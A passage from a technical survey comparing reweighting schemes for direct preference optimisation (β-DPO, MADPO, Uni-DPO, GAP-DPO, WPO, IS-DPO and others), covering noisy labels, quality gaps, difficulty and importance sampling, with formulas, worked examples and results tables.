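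A trained policy gives only an estimate of the margin, and the estimate can be wrong where the data are most useful. If a model prefers a fluent but mistaken answer about a drug interaction, a pharmacist's correct label will contradict that preference. Dr. DPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO would reduce the label's influence on training. Some other schemes treat the same disagreement as a sign that the comparison is hard and give it more weight.

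Even a perfect estimate of the margin would not distinguish labelling mistakes from minority views. If everyone prefers the first response but 30 per cent of labels are flipped, the first response wins 70 per cent of the recorded votes. It also wins 70 per cent if nobody makes a mistake and 30 per cent of people sincerely prefer the second. The model behind FA-DPO and RW-DPO gives the two cases the same probability. Asking more people would measure the 70 per cent more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct. Asking the same people again could help, because they would usually repeat a settled preference but seldom a careless mistake. None of these methods takes the annotator's identity as an input.

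Cho and colleagues checked PLC-DPO against real disagreement between annotators in the MultiPref data. The average tie weight was 0.081 on the 4,413 pairs where annotators agreed, 0.090 on the 4,774 where they were divided, and 0.100 on the 1,274 where most reported a tie. The averages rise in the expected order, but the differences are tiny, and a higher tie weight doesn't explain why annotators disagreed.

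They also compared the flip weight on 8,000 unaltered UltraFeedback pairs with the scores of a separate reward model, which disagreed with 23 per cent of the labels. A randomly chosen pair with a disputed label had a higher flip weight than one with an undisputed label 78 per cent of the time. The same reward model was the judge in most of their win-rate tests, and in Luo and colleagues' test. If it shares the majority's preference for longer answers, for instance, a method could get a higher win rate by discounting sincere votes for short ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, PLC-DPO still beat DPO for Qwen2.5-7B on the Vicuna prompts, but it won 61 per cent of comparisons instead of 77.

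### What injected flips can measure

Flipping labels deliberately lets researchers measure how much damage a given number of random errors does, and how many of a method's flags are right. In the test on Qwen, a real language model, RW-DPO flagged 30 to 31 per cent of the flipped labels and 11 to 13 per cent of the others. Between 24 and 50 per cent of its flags were right, compared with 91 per cent in the simulation with clear-cut flips.

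Random label flips fall on easy and difficult pairs alike, whereas annotators presumably make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. A wrong label on a near-tie is harder to detect than a preference for gibberish over a sensible reply, and it also does less harm. Experiments with random flips may therefore exaggerate both the damage from labelling errors and a method's ability to find them.

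Real labelling errors can also be systematic. If many annotators reward length or confident wording, a policy will learn that bias as readily as a genuine preference. Luo and colleagues construct a case in which a minority of flips all follow the same false rule. The initial DPO fit moves towards that rule, and RW-DPO stays near it. In their simulations with flips tied to an irrelevant feature, RW-DPO's error in estimating the preferences was 0.526, slightly better than its rivals but about three times the 0.167 obtained with correct labels. Tests with random flips are unlikely to reveal this weakness, because random flips cancel out on average.

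The data with no added flips also contains mistakes. The UltraFeedback labels come from a judge model's scores, so experiments on them test robustness to random changes in model-generated labels and provide little evidence about human annotators. When PLC-DPO or RW-DPO beats DPO on the unaltered data, it may have corrected existing errors or only reduced DPO's tendency to overfit. A more direct test would have several people rejudge a sample of the flagged comparisons and an equal number of unflagged ones, without knowing which were flagged.

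## Weighting comparisons by quality gap and difficulty

A correctly labelled comparison can still teach a model very little if one response is so much worse that the policy learns the difference within a few updates, or if the two are so alike that few people would care which one the model wrote. Several schemes try to reduce the influence of such comparisons by measuring their quality gap and difficulty. The quality gap is the difference between the scores a judge or reward model gives the two responses. They measure difficulty by the policy's margin $m$, where a low or negative margin means that the policy has not yet learned the pair.

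### Disagreement over wide gaps

Researchers disagree about whether preference pairs with a narrow or a wide quality gap make good training data. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes narrow-gap pairs as high-quality and informative, while *Omni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes wide-gap pairs as high-quality and treats narrow-gap pairs as ambiguous.

Wu and colleagues, who also introduced Dr. DPO, concluded from experiments on Anthropic's dialogue data that a low $\beta$ lets the policy overfit pairs that are easy to tell apart. They treated the original pairs as narrow-gap data. For wide-gap data, they kept the chosen responses and replaced each rejected one with text from a small model, a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. On the narrow-gap data, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered Pythia-1.4B's win rate from 42 to 33 per cent, but on the wide-gap data a higher $\beta$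 improved it.

Both views may be correct for the data they are based on. When a weak model writes every rejected response, the policy can lower the loss by learning to recognise that model's writing. A narrow gap often means the label is close to random when a strong judge scores responses from similar sources. The cause of the gap matters more than its size, and it cannot be determined from the score alone.

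### β-DPO adjusts β for each batch

β-DPO raises $\beta$ for batches that the policy already finds easy and lowers it for difficult ones:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar m - m_0)\big]\,\beta_0.$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average margin in the batch, calculated with the base value $\beta_0 = 0.1$, and $m_0$ is a running average over recent batches. The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly $\beta$ is adjusted and worked best between 0.6 and 1.0. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a batch whose average margin is 0.5 below the running average gets a $\beta$ of 0.07, and a batch 0.5 above it gets 0.13.

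Wu and colleagues describe a lower $\beta$ as allowing more aggressive updates, because the policy must then move further from the reference model before a comparison stops influencing it. But a lower $\beta$ also makes the influence of pairs within a batch more equal. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with a margin of −2 has about 19 times as much influence on the update as one with a margin of 3. At $\beta = 0.07$, with the same probabilities, it has only about 7 times as much. Lowering $\beta$ for a difficult batch therefore gives its hardest pairs a smaller share of the update.

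β-DPO also filters each batch. It keeps 80 per cent of the comparisons, drawn at random with a preference for those whose margins are close to the running average:

$$p(m) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{2s^2}\Big),$$

where $s$ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the margins. Wu and colleagues regard a very high margin as a sign that a pair has little left to teach, and a very low one as a possible labelling error.

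They tested the two parts on Anthropic's dialogues. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen response.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2 | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Batch-level β only | 27.2 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
| Filtering only | 29.0 | – | 53.4 |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.2 | 48.7 | 57.1 |

Filtering helped the smallest model more than varying $\beta$ did, but varying $\beta$ helped the largest model more. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 40.4 to 43.4 per cent. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled rate rose from 21.0 to 23.6 per cent, but the unadjusted rate fell from 21.6 to 20.4 per cent.

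### Objections to a shared β

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) raises three objections to β-DPO. A batch usually contains both easy and difficult pairs, so a single $\beta$ for the batch is a compromise. The formula can also produce a negative $\beta$, and the filter discards comparisons that may still be useful.

Averaging margins over a mixed batch removes most of the variation between pairs. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 64 randomly chosen ones has a standard deviation of only 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta$ would then typically vary by about 15 per cent from batch to batch, mostly by chance, regardless of which value would suit each pair. This may be why varying $\beta$ alone added only about one point for the two smaller models.

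A negative $\beta$ would be very unlikely under the same assumptions, since the batch average would have to fall 1.67 below the running average. But Rho's restatement of the formula omits the factor $\beta_0$ from the margin, which makes every deviation ten times as large and would give about a quarter of batches a negative $\beta$. If Rho's experiments used the restated version, they put β-DPO at a disadvantage.

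Wu and colleagues found that giving each pair its own $\beta$ worsened results. They tested mixtures of wide-gap and narrow-gap dialogues. With 10 per cent wide-gap data, DPO scored 50.2 per cent, the per-pair version 49.2 and the batch version 57.7. With 40 per cent, the scores were 29.2, 16.8 and 34.9. Replacing the policy's margin with a separate reward model's scores did not help. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with SimPO as the base method, the per-pair version lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7 to 49.1 per cent, while the batch version raised it to 54.9.

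One possible reason is that the formula can make a pair's $\beta$ negative. If the running average is 1 and $\alpha = 0.6$, a pair with a margin of −2 gets a $\beta$ of −0.08. This reverses the update, so training pushes the policy towards the rejected response. These results count against this formula for per-pair $\beta$, but they do not rule out per-pair weights that remain positive.

### MADPO takes its weights from a reward model

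Rho's method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the comparisons. It then weights each pair's DPO loss according to $h$, the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The aim is to make narrow gaps count as if they were wider and wide gaps as if they were narrower. A coefficient $c$ sets the amount of stretching:

$$c(|h|) = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(|h|-\tau)}}.$$

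It is close to $c_{\max}$, a number above 1, for very narrow gaps, passes through 1 at the threshold $\tau$, and approaches $c_{\min}$, a number below 1, for very wide ones. The setting $\lambda$ controls how sharp the change is. The pair weight is

$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma\big(c(|h|)\,h\big)}{\sigma(h)} \ \text{ for } h > -\tau, \qquad w(h) = 1 \ \text{ for } h \le -\tau.$$

Suppose the true gap between two responses is $h$ and many annotators judge them. Labels that favour the better response get a weight of $\sigma(ch)/\sigma(h)$, and the opposite labels get a weight of $\sigma(-ch)/\sigma(-h)$. The weighted labels are then distributed as if the gap were $ch$, and Rho proves that the best margin is exactly $ch$ for gaps below the threshold.

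The effect is much weaker for wide gaps, so MADPO does little to reduce overfitting on obvious pairs. With $c_{\max} = 2$, $c_{\min} = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 2$, the coefficient for a gap of 4 is about 0.6, but the best margin falls only from 4 to 3.93, because the opposite label keeps its full weight beyond the threshold. When the reward model agrees with the label, the weight stays between 0.83 and 1.21 at these settings and returns to 1 as the gap becomes very large.

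Its largest effect is on labels that conflict with the reward model's scores. At $\tau = 7$, a label with $h = -1$ gets a weight of 0.45 and one with $h = -4$ a weight of 0.03. Once $h$ falls to $-\tau$, the weight returns to 1. Rho added this cutoff because the weights on some strongly conflicting labels would otherwise grow without limit. As a result, MADPO gives almost no weight to labels that conflict moderately but trains at full strength on those that conflict most, which are the most likely to be wrong.

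The experiments used Gemma-3-270M, a very small model, and 10,000 comparisons of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, on a scale from −3 to 3, and random noise made the simulated annotator sometimes choose the worse response. In the "High Quality" data, the fine-tuned model wrote both responses. In the "Low Quality" data, one response was a positive review from the model and the other a real negative review, so the quality gap was wide. The "Medium Quality" data combined both kinds. None of these names refers to wrong labels. The table gives the average true reward of each trained policy.

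| Method | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| IPO | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| β-DPO | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| MADPO | 2.23 | 2.23 | 1.95 |

MADPO's lead over β-DPO is largest on the "High" data, where quality gaps are narrow and the worse response most often wins by chance. This is what one would expect if the gain came from discounting disputed labels.

A smaller effective $\beta$ is another possible explanation. On the "Medium" and "Low" data, performance kept improving as Rho raised $\tau$ to 10, the highest value tested. No true gap in these data can exceed 6, so at a threshold of 7 or 10 MADPO stretches the gap of nearly every pair. If $c$ were 2 for every pair, the best policy would be the same as for DPO with half the $\beta$. Rho kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for every method and tried six configurations of MADPO and five of β-DPO, but only one of DPO. A version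 of MADPO that only stretched narrow gaps did about as well as the full method. Rho describes the small model and the synthetic labels as limitations.

### Uni-DPO combines quality and difficulty

Peng and colleagues use both measurements. Their method, first called Omni-DPO, appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Uni-DPO*. It multiplies the DPO loss of each comparison by two weights and adds a small imitation term:

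$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w_{\text{qual}}\, w_{\text{perf}} \log\sigma(m) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{c-NLL}}.$$

The quality weight increases with the difference between the scores $S_w$ and $S_l$ of the two responses, which can come from people, a strong model or a reward model:

$$w_{\text{qual}} = \sigma\big(\eta\,(S_w - S_l)\big).$$

With $\eta = 0.7$, a gap of 4 gives a weight of 0.94 and a gap of 0.4 gives 0.57.

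The performance weight falls as the policy learns the pair. It derives from focal loss, which computer-vision researchers developed to stop easy examples from dominating the training of object detectors. Applied directly to DPO, it would be $\sigma(-m)^k$, where a larger $k$ discounts learned pairs more strongly. Peng and colleagues found this version unstable. They argue that it also demands an ever larger improvement over the reference model on pairs that the reference model already ranked well. Their final version ignores the reference model. It takes the policy's average log-probability per token for the chosen response, $\bar\ell_w$, and for the rejected one, $\bar\ell_l$, and compares the difference with a fixed threshold $\tau_{\text{ref}}$:

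$$w_{\text{perf}} = \sigma\big(\tau_{\text{ref}} - \beta\,(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l)\big)^{k}.$$

The experiments use $k = 3$. The imitation term raises the probability of a chosen response only if the response has a high score and the policy now assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. The term is meant to stop DPO from lowering the probability of good chosen responses.

The models in the table below train on preferences over UltraFeedback prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates, and all figures are percentages.

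| Model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | Uni-DPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | Uni-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 15.5 | 19.4 | 23.8 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 43.7 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 37.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | – | 53.2 | 54.7 | – | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 20.9 | 25.8 | – | 39.5 | 43.5 |

On the strict score of IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the base version of Llama scored 38.1 with Uni-DPO and 40.5 with either rival method, so Peng and colleagues' statement that Uni-DPO wins on every benchmark is not quite true. After training on 20,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.6 across eight mathematics benchmarks with DPO, 53.7 with SimPO and 56.8 with Uni-DPO.

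The method's parts were removed one at a time. For the base Llama model, removing the quality weight lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 23.8 to 19.7, and removing the performance weight lowered it to 22.1. Removing length normalisation lowered it to 5.2, below the SFT model's 5.7. For the instruct model, removing length normalisation made almost no difference, while removing either weight lowered the score by about three points. The weights thus appear to help both models, but they cannot explain all of the method's advantage over ordinary DPO on the base model.

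Peng and colleagues also tested directly for overfitting. Without the performance weight, the training and evaluation losses showed a pattern that they identify as overfitting, and adding the weight largely removed it. This supports the claim that repeated updates on pairs the model has already learned are harmful, although the effect on benchmark scores was modest. On SedarEval, another test of answer quality, the base model's overall score was higher without the weight (40.5) than with it (38.5).

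### Changing the target margin

A scheme can also change the margin at which a comparison counts as learned. SimPO subtracts a fixed target $t$ from the margin $m$ inside the sigmoid, so the pull becomes $\sigma(t-m)$. Raising $t$ from 0 to 1 increases the pull from 0.047 to 0.119 for a pair at a margin of 3, and from 0.881 to 0.953 for a pair at −2. A higher target therefore increases the pull proportionally more for the learned pair than for the misranked one, so applying the same target to every pair is a poor way to concentrate on difficult ones.

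*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) proposes varying target margins, in a method called γ-DPO when applied to the DPO loss. In its results, neither γ-DPO nor β-DPO consistently beat the other. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average of two AlpacaEval 2 scores and Arena-Hard was 40.7 per cent with DPO, 42.0 with γ-DPO and 42.9 with β-DPO. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the averages were 19.9, 21.0 and 20.5, in the same order.

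For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plain DPO's scores differ between papers by more than any of these schemes improved on DPO. DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 40.4 per cent in Wu and colleagues' work, 43.7 in Peng and colleagues' and 46.8 in the γ-DPO results. Variations in training data and software can cause differences this large. Peng and colleagues had to re-evaluate SimPO because a new version of the AlpacaEval software was incompatible with the old one. Comparing a new method's score with a DPO score from another paper is therefore unreliable.

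### Four comparisons under each rule

An example with four comparisons brings out the differences between the rules:

- Learned: a clear explanation beats gibberish. The score gap is 4 and the policy's margin is 3.
- Unlearned: a correct answer about a drug interaction beats a fluent but mistaken one. The score gap is 4 and the margin is −2.
- Near-tie: two summaries differ by one adjective. The score gap is 0.4 and the margin is 0.
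- Flipped: an annotator clicked the wrong button on a pair with a clear winner. The policy's margin for the recorded label is −2.

The result for the flipped comparison also depends on the scorer. The recorded label gets a gap of −4 from a scorer that recognises the better response, but 4 from one that shares the annotator's mistake.

The DPO row gives the pull of each comparison, and the MADPO and Uni-DPO rows give the factor by which each scheme multiplies that pull. The β-DPO row gives the filter's weight for each pair, scaled so that a pair at the running average has weight 1. The average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. MADPO uses $c_{\max} = 2$, $c_{\min} = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. The Uni-DPO row uses the simpler performance weight $\sigma(-m)^3$ and includes the extra gradient that arises because this weight changes with the margin.

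| Rule | Learned | Unlearned | Near-tie | Flipped, scorer right | Flipped, scorer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (pull) | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| β-DPO filter | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MADPO, τ = 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| MADPO, τ = 7 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| Uni-DPO | 0.0004 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.20 |

When the scorer is right, Uni-DPO works as intended and gives the learned pair almost no weight, upweights the unlearned one and downweights the other two. When the scorer is wrong, it upweights the flipped label exactly as much as the unlearned pair. β-DPO's filter avoids pairs with very negative margins, which protects the policy from the flipped label but also makes little use of the drug-interaction answer, the most useful of the four comparisons. MADPO does not use the policy's margin, so it cannot distinguish the learned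 pair from the unlearned one.

A rule based only on the policy's margin cannot distinguish a correctly labelled pair that the policy has yet to learn from a pair with a flipped label when their margins are identical. Giving misranked pairs more weight therefore also amplifies labelling errors. The reliability weights in Dr. DPO and similar methods give misranked pairs less weight, which also reduces the influence of correct pairs that the policy has yet to learn.

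Whether to give misranked pairs more weight depends on how accurate the model already is. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are flipped and the model ranks the better response first in 80 per cent of pairs, regardless of whether the label is correct. It will contradict 18 correct labels and 8 flipped ones, so most of the labels it contradicts are correct. If its accuracy rises to 95 per cent, it will contradict about 4.5 correct labels and 9.5 flipped ones, and giving those pairs more weight will mostly reinforce errors. A rule that favours misranked pairs is therefore safest early in training, but Uni-DPO applies the same rule throughout. Its quality weight helps only if the scorer's mistakes differ from those in the labels. On UltraFeedback, reusing the judge scores from which the labels were derived would provide no independent check.

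### How the schemes cope with wrong labels

The main experiments on β-DPO, MADPO and Uni-DPO do not include deliberately flipped labels, so they do not directly measure how much these schemes strengthen or weaken the effect of such errors. The closest evidence is a filtering test by Wu and colleagues on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues. They ranked the comparisons in each batch by gradient size and removed the largest 20 per cent, the smallest 20 per cent, or 10 per cent from each end. Removing the comparisons with the largest gradients worked best, and Wu and colleagues suggest that these are especially prone to flipped labels.

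This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule of focusing on difficult pairs. The discarded comparisons were the ones the policy ranked worst, and Uni-DPO would give these more weight if their score gaps were wide. But Wu and colleagues used small Pythia models with human labels, while Peng and colleagues used larger models with labels or scores from strong judges. If human labels contain more independent mistakes, both results could be correct. Comparing the two strategies on the same data at several known rates of flipped labels would resolve much of the disagreement.

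The best filtering ratio also depended on the model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it was 0.3 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.5 for Pythia-410M, which they take to mean that smaller models need stricter filtering.

### Choosing pairs by their effect on the goal

Selecting comparisons before training amounts to giving each one a weight of 0 or 1. The gap and the margin are indirect guides to a pair's value. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates whether a DPO update on the pair would improve the quantity the developer ultimately cares about.

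The setting is personalised writing, such as product reviews in a particular user's style. Each prompt has one text that the user wrote and no preference labels. A developer can generate several candidate responses and pair them in many ways. Some earlier methods choose the candidate with the highest implicit reward as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. These choices depend only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the candidates, and may have little to do with the user's style.

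Jin and colleagues start from a utility $q(y)$, a score for how well a response suits the user. To increase the policy's average utility, training should raise the probability of each response in proportion to its utility. A DPO update raises the probability of one response and lowers that of another. The overlap between these two directions gives a first estimate of how much the update would improve the average utility. Calculating it exactly would require a separate gradient for every candidate, which is too expensive for a large model. Jin and colleagues therefore assume that the gradients of different responses have about the same length and point in unrelated directions. If the policy is also still close to the model that generated the candidates, the estimated improvement is proportional to

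$$\sigma(-\hat z)\,\big[q(y^+) - q(y^-)\big],$$

where $\hat z$ is the pair's margin under an earlier or auxiliary model. For each prompt, their method, GAP-DPO, selects the pair with the highest value.

Suppose three candidates have utilities of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.16. The model ranks the best candidate above the worst by a margin of 2, but below the middle one by a margin of 1. The best and worst candidates have the largest utility gap, but the model has already learned to rank them correctly, so their pair scores $0.119 \times 0.30 = 0.036$. The best and middle candidates score $0.731 \times 0.06 = 0.044$, so GAP-DPO selects them. Using the utility gap alone would select the best and the worst.

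The assumption about gradients is weakest for near-ties. If two responses share most of their text, their gradients also overlap. When the gradients have equal length and cosine similarity $\rho$, the estimated improvement is multiplied by $1-\rho$. The selection rule omits this factor, so it tends to overrate pairs of nearly identical responses. The improvement would remain positive, which is consistent with Jin and colleagues' proof that their conclusion still holds under limited overlap.

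The experiments used Llama-2-7B, with texts from 50 users and ten candidates per prompt. A candidate's utility was its ROUGE score, which measures the words and phrases it shares with the user's own text. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on held-out texts. The DPO baseline used the user's own text as the chosen response and a sample from the base model as the rejected one, while DICE selected pairs by implicit reward.

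| Method | Abstracts | Product reviews | News headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| DPO | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| DICE | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Utility gap only | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| GAP-DPO | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Ordinary DPO did worse than the SFT model on three of the four tasks, even though its chosen responses were the user's own writing. Its rejected responses came from a model without SFT, so the pairs may have been too easy to separate, as in Wu and colleagues' wide-gap data. Selecting pairs by utility improved every score in the table. The difficulty factor $\sigma(-\hat z)$ added very little except on headlines.

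GAP-DPO selects its training pairs by ROUGE, which is also a main test measure, so the test favours it over methods that select pairs without ROUGE. METEOR, the other test measure, also compares the wording with the user's text, and on book reviews ordinary DPO scored higher on it than GAP-DPO (0.314 against 0.299). No person judged whether the texts sounded like the user. Because ROUGE determines which response wins, there are no random annotation errors, but any fault in ROUGE affects every label in the same direction. For example, a response that reuses the user's words clumsily could beat one that captures the user's style in different words.

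Jin and colleagues also tried generating new candidates and selecting new pairs after every pass over the data. This gave no clear advantage over choosing the pairs once and training on them for several passes, even though the difficulty of each pair changes during training as the policy's margins shift.

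## Weighting comparisons by what the model itself would write

Jin and colleagues could estimate the value of a pair only while the policy stayed close to the model that wrote the candidates. In many preference datasets, the two are far apart before training begins. When a small model trains on two polished essays by larger models, it shifts probability between two texts it would almost never write. Its own answers improve only if what it learns generalises from features that the essays share with its drafts.

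Any long response has a very low probability, even one the model wrote itself. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. A more useful measure compares each token's probability with those of the tokens the model would normally choose.

The mismatch also changes during training, as the policy drifts away from the responses it would have written at the start. Importance sampling corrects for this drift, while Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) mainly addresses the mismatch in data that other models wrote.

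### WPO's pair weight

Zhou and colleagues derive their weight from an imaginary sampling procedure. Pick a prompt from the dataset, let the current policy write two responses, and keep the pair only if the dataset already contains it with a label. Because the policy writes the two responses independently, each comparison turns up in proportion to the product of their probabilities. Running DPO on the surviving pairs is therefore equivalent to running it on the original dataset with a pair weight:

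$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\log\sigma(m), \qquad w(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

These raw weights vary far too much to use. If two 100-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the first gets about five billion times the weight of the second. WPO instead uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which reduces the ratio to 1.25:

$$w(y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

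This length normalisation makes training practical, but the weights no longer match how often the policy would produce each pair.

They also penalise prompts with many good answers. A poem can continue in so many ways that even the policy's own lines have low token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by dividing each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point:

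$$w(y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\Big),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. They call this sampled alignment. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divisor is 0.82. An alternative, greedy alignment, divides by the highest probability, here 0.9, so its weights never exceed 1.

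In the example below, the divisor is the geometric mean of these averages over a response, and it is the same for both responses in each pair.

| Comparison | Mean token probability, chosen and rejected | Divisor | Pair weight without alignment | Pair weight with sampled alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg question, policy's own drafts | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Egg question, another model's essays | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
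| Poem, policy's own drafts | 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1.03 |

Without alignment, the policy's own poems get less weight than another model's essays about eggs. With alignment, both pairs of the policy's own drafts get weights close to 1. At a margin of zero, DPO would give every comparison a pull of 0.50, but aligned WPO gives the essays only 0.10.

### Holding the weight constant

WPO recomputes the weight at each update but treats it as a fixed number when taking the gradient. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making both responses less probable, since a smaller weight shrinks any positive loss.

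Suppose a comparison has a margin of zero and a chosen response of 100 tokens, and $\beta$ is 0.01, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Leaving aside alignment and the pair weight, which scales both effects equally, the DPO gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response with strength $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$. If the gradient also flowed through the weight, that would lower the log-probability with strength $0.693/100 = 0.0069$, so the net effect would be to make the chosen response less likely.

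### Experiments with WPO

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 63,000 UltraFeedback comparisons between responses written by other models. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 20.6 per cent with DPO to 24.4 per cent with WPO, and Llama's rose from 28.2 to 33.8 per cent. These are averages over five runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.4 points.

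Much of Mistral's gain depended on aligning the weights. It scored 22.0 with unaligned weights, 23.0 with greedy alignment and 24.4 with sampled alignment. Adding the weights to IPO raised its score from 25.0 to 29.4, but raised SimPO's only from 21.5 to 21.9. Unweighted IPO scored slightly higher than WPO with the DPO loss, although WPO had the higher win rate without length adjustment.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that WPO's weight is an exact correction only if the data came from a uniform policy, which writes every possible response with equal probability. The exact correction is an importance weight, the policy's probability of a response divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. WPO omits this division, although responses that the original model favoured already occur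 more often in the data. If the policy itself wrote the data and has not changed since, the correct weight is 1 for every comparison, which WPO's weight alignment tries to approximate.

Their own tests of WPO, on one dataset of Reddit summaries and one of short chatbot answers, gave mixed results. A large reward model judged the outputs in place of humans. WPO beat DPO by 1.0 to 3.3 points on three of four summarisation models and lost by 0.3 on the fourth. It also lost on both chatbot models, by 1.5 and 3.1 points. All but one of these results come from a single run. The SFT model had written the stored responses, so there was less mismatch to correct than in UltraFeedback.

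### Importance sampling for direct alignment

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, do include the denominator. They assume that the reference model wrote the data, and multiply each comparison's DPO loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

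If both models can produce the same responses, the weighted average over the stored data has the same expected value as the DPO loss on new responses from the current policy. The method, IS-DPO, can therefore approximate online training without generating text. But the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every weight is 1 at the first update, whoever wrote the responses. The weights can correct for the policy's later drift from the reference model, but not for a mismatch between the dataset and the policy that existed before training.

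This weight depends on the sum of the two implicit rewards, whereas the margin depends on their difference. In the egg comparison from the first section, the two log-probabilities changed by 5 and −15, which add up to −10 and give a weight of $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045. DPO would still give this comparison a pull of 0.119, but IS-DPO practically removes it from training.

Long responses make the weights unstable because each ratio is a product over tokens. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and the log-ratio of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The log of the weight then has a standard deviation of 2. If the log-weight is normally distributed, 10,000 weighted comparisons give an estimate about as precise as 180 equally weighted ones. With 50 tokens per response, the estimate is about as precise as one from 3,700 equally weighted comparisons.

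IS-DPO limits this variance by capping the weight. With a cap of 2.7, a comparison with a true weight of 7.4 counts for just over a third of what it should, so the average moves back towards the original data. Lowering the cap increases bias and reduces variance. The paper's printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, which would make the cap a floor, but the abstract describes an upper limit. In the experiments, a cap of about 2.7 worked best, with a win rate of around 92 per cent on summaries.

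Ackermann and colleagues reduce the variance in another way. They apply importance weights to the reward model in RLHF and raise each ratio to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 22,000 into 1.01. This makes the weights almost equal, and an ablation suggests that they contributed little. Ordinary reinforcement learning won 59.6 per cent of comparisons. Changing only the KL penalty's reference model raised this to 67.5 per cent, and adding one round of reweighting raised it to 68.6. A further round raised it to 71.7.

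### What IS-DPO achieved

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model to label the data and judge the results. With weak regularisation ($\beta = 0.01$), most other methods peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the training data and then declined. IS-DPO kept improving or held steady over two passes, while staying much closer to the reference model. χPO also avoided the decline.

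The average importance weight fell during training, so IS-DPO made smaller and smaller updates. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as implicit early stopping. It can prevent overoptimisation, but much of the benefit may therefore come from training less rather than from a better estimate of the online loss.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers over the dataset's chosen responses 74.0 per cent of the time, against 71.1 per cent for DPO's. Models trained on UltraFeedback had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 6.33 per cent with IS-DPO, 5.81 with DPO and 6.85 with χPO. Other models wrote the responses in both datasets, so the assumption behind the importance weight did not hold in either test.

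### When an unlikely response is the lesson

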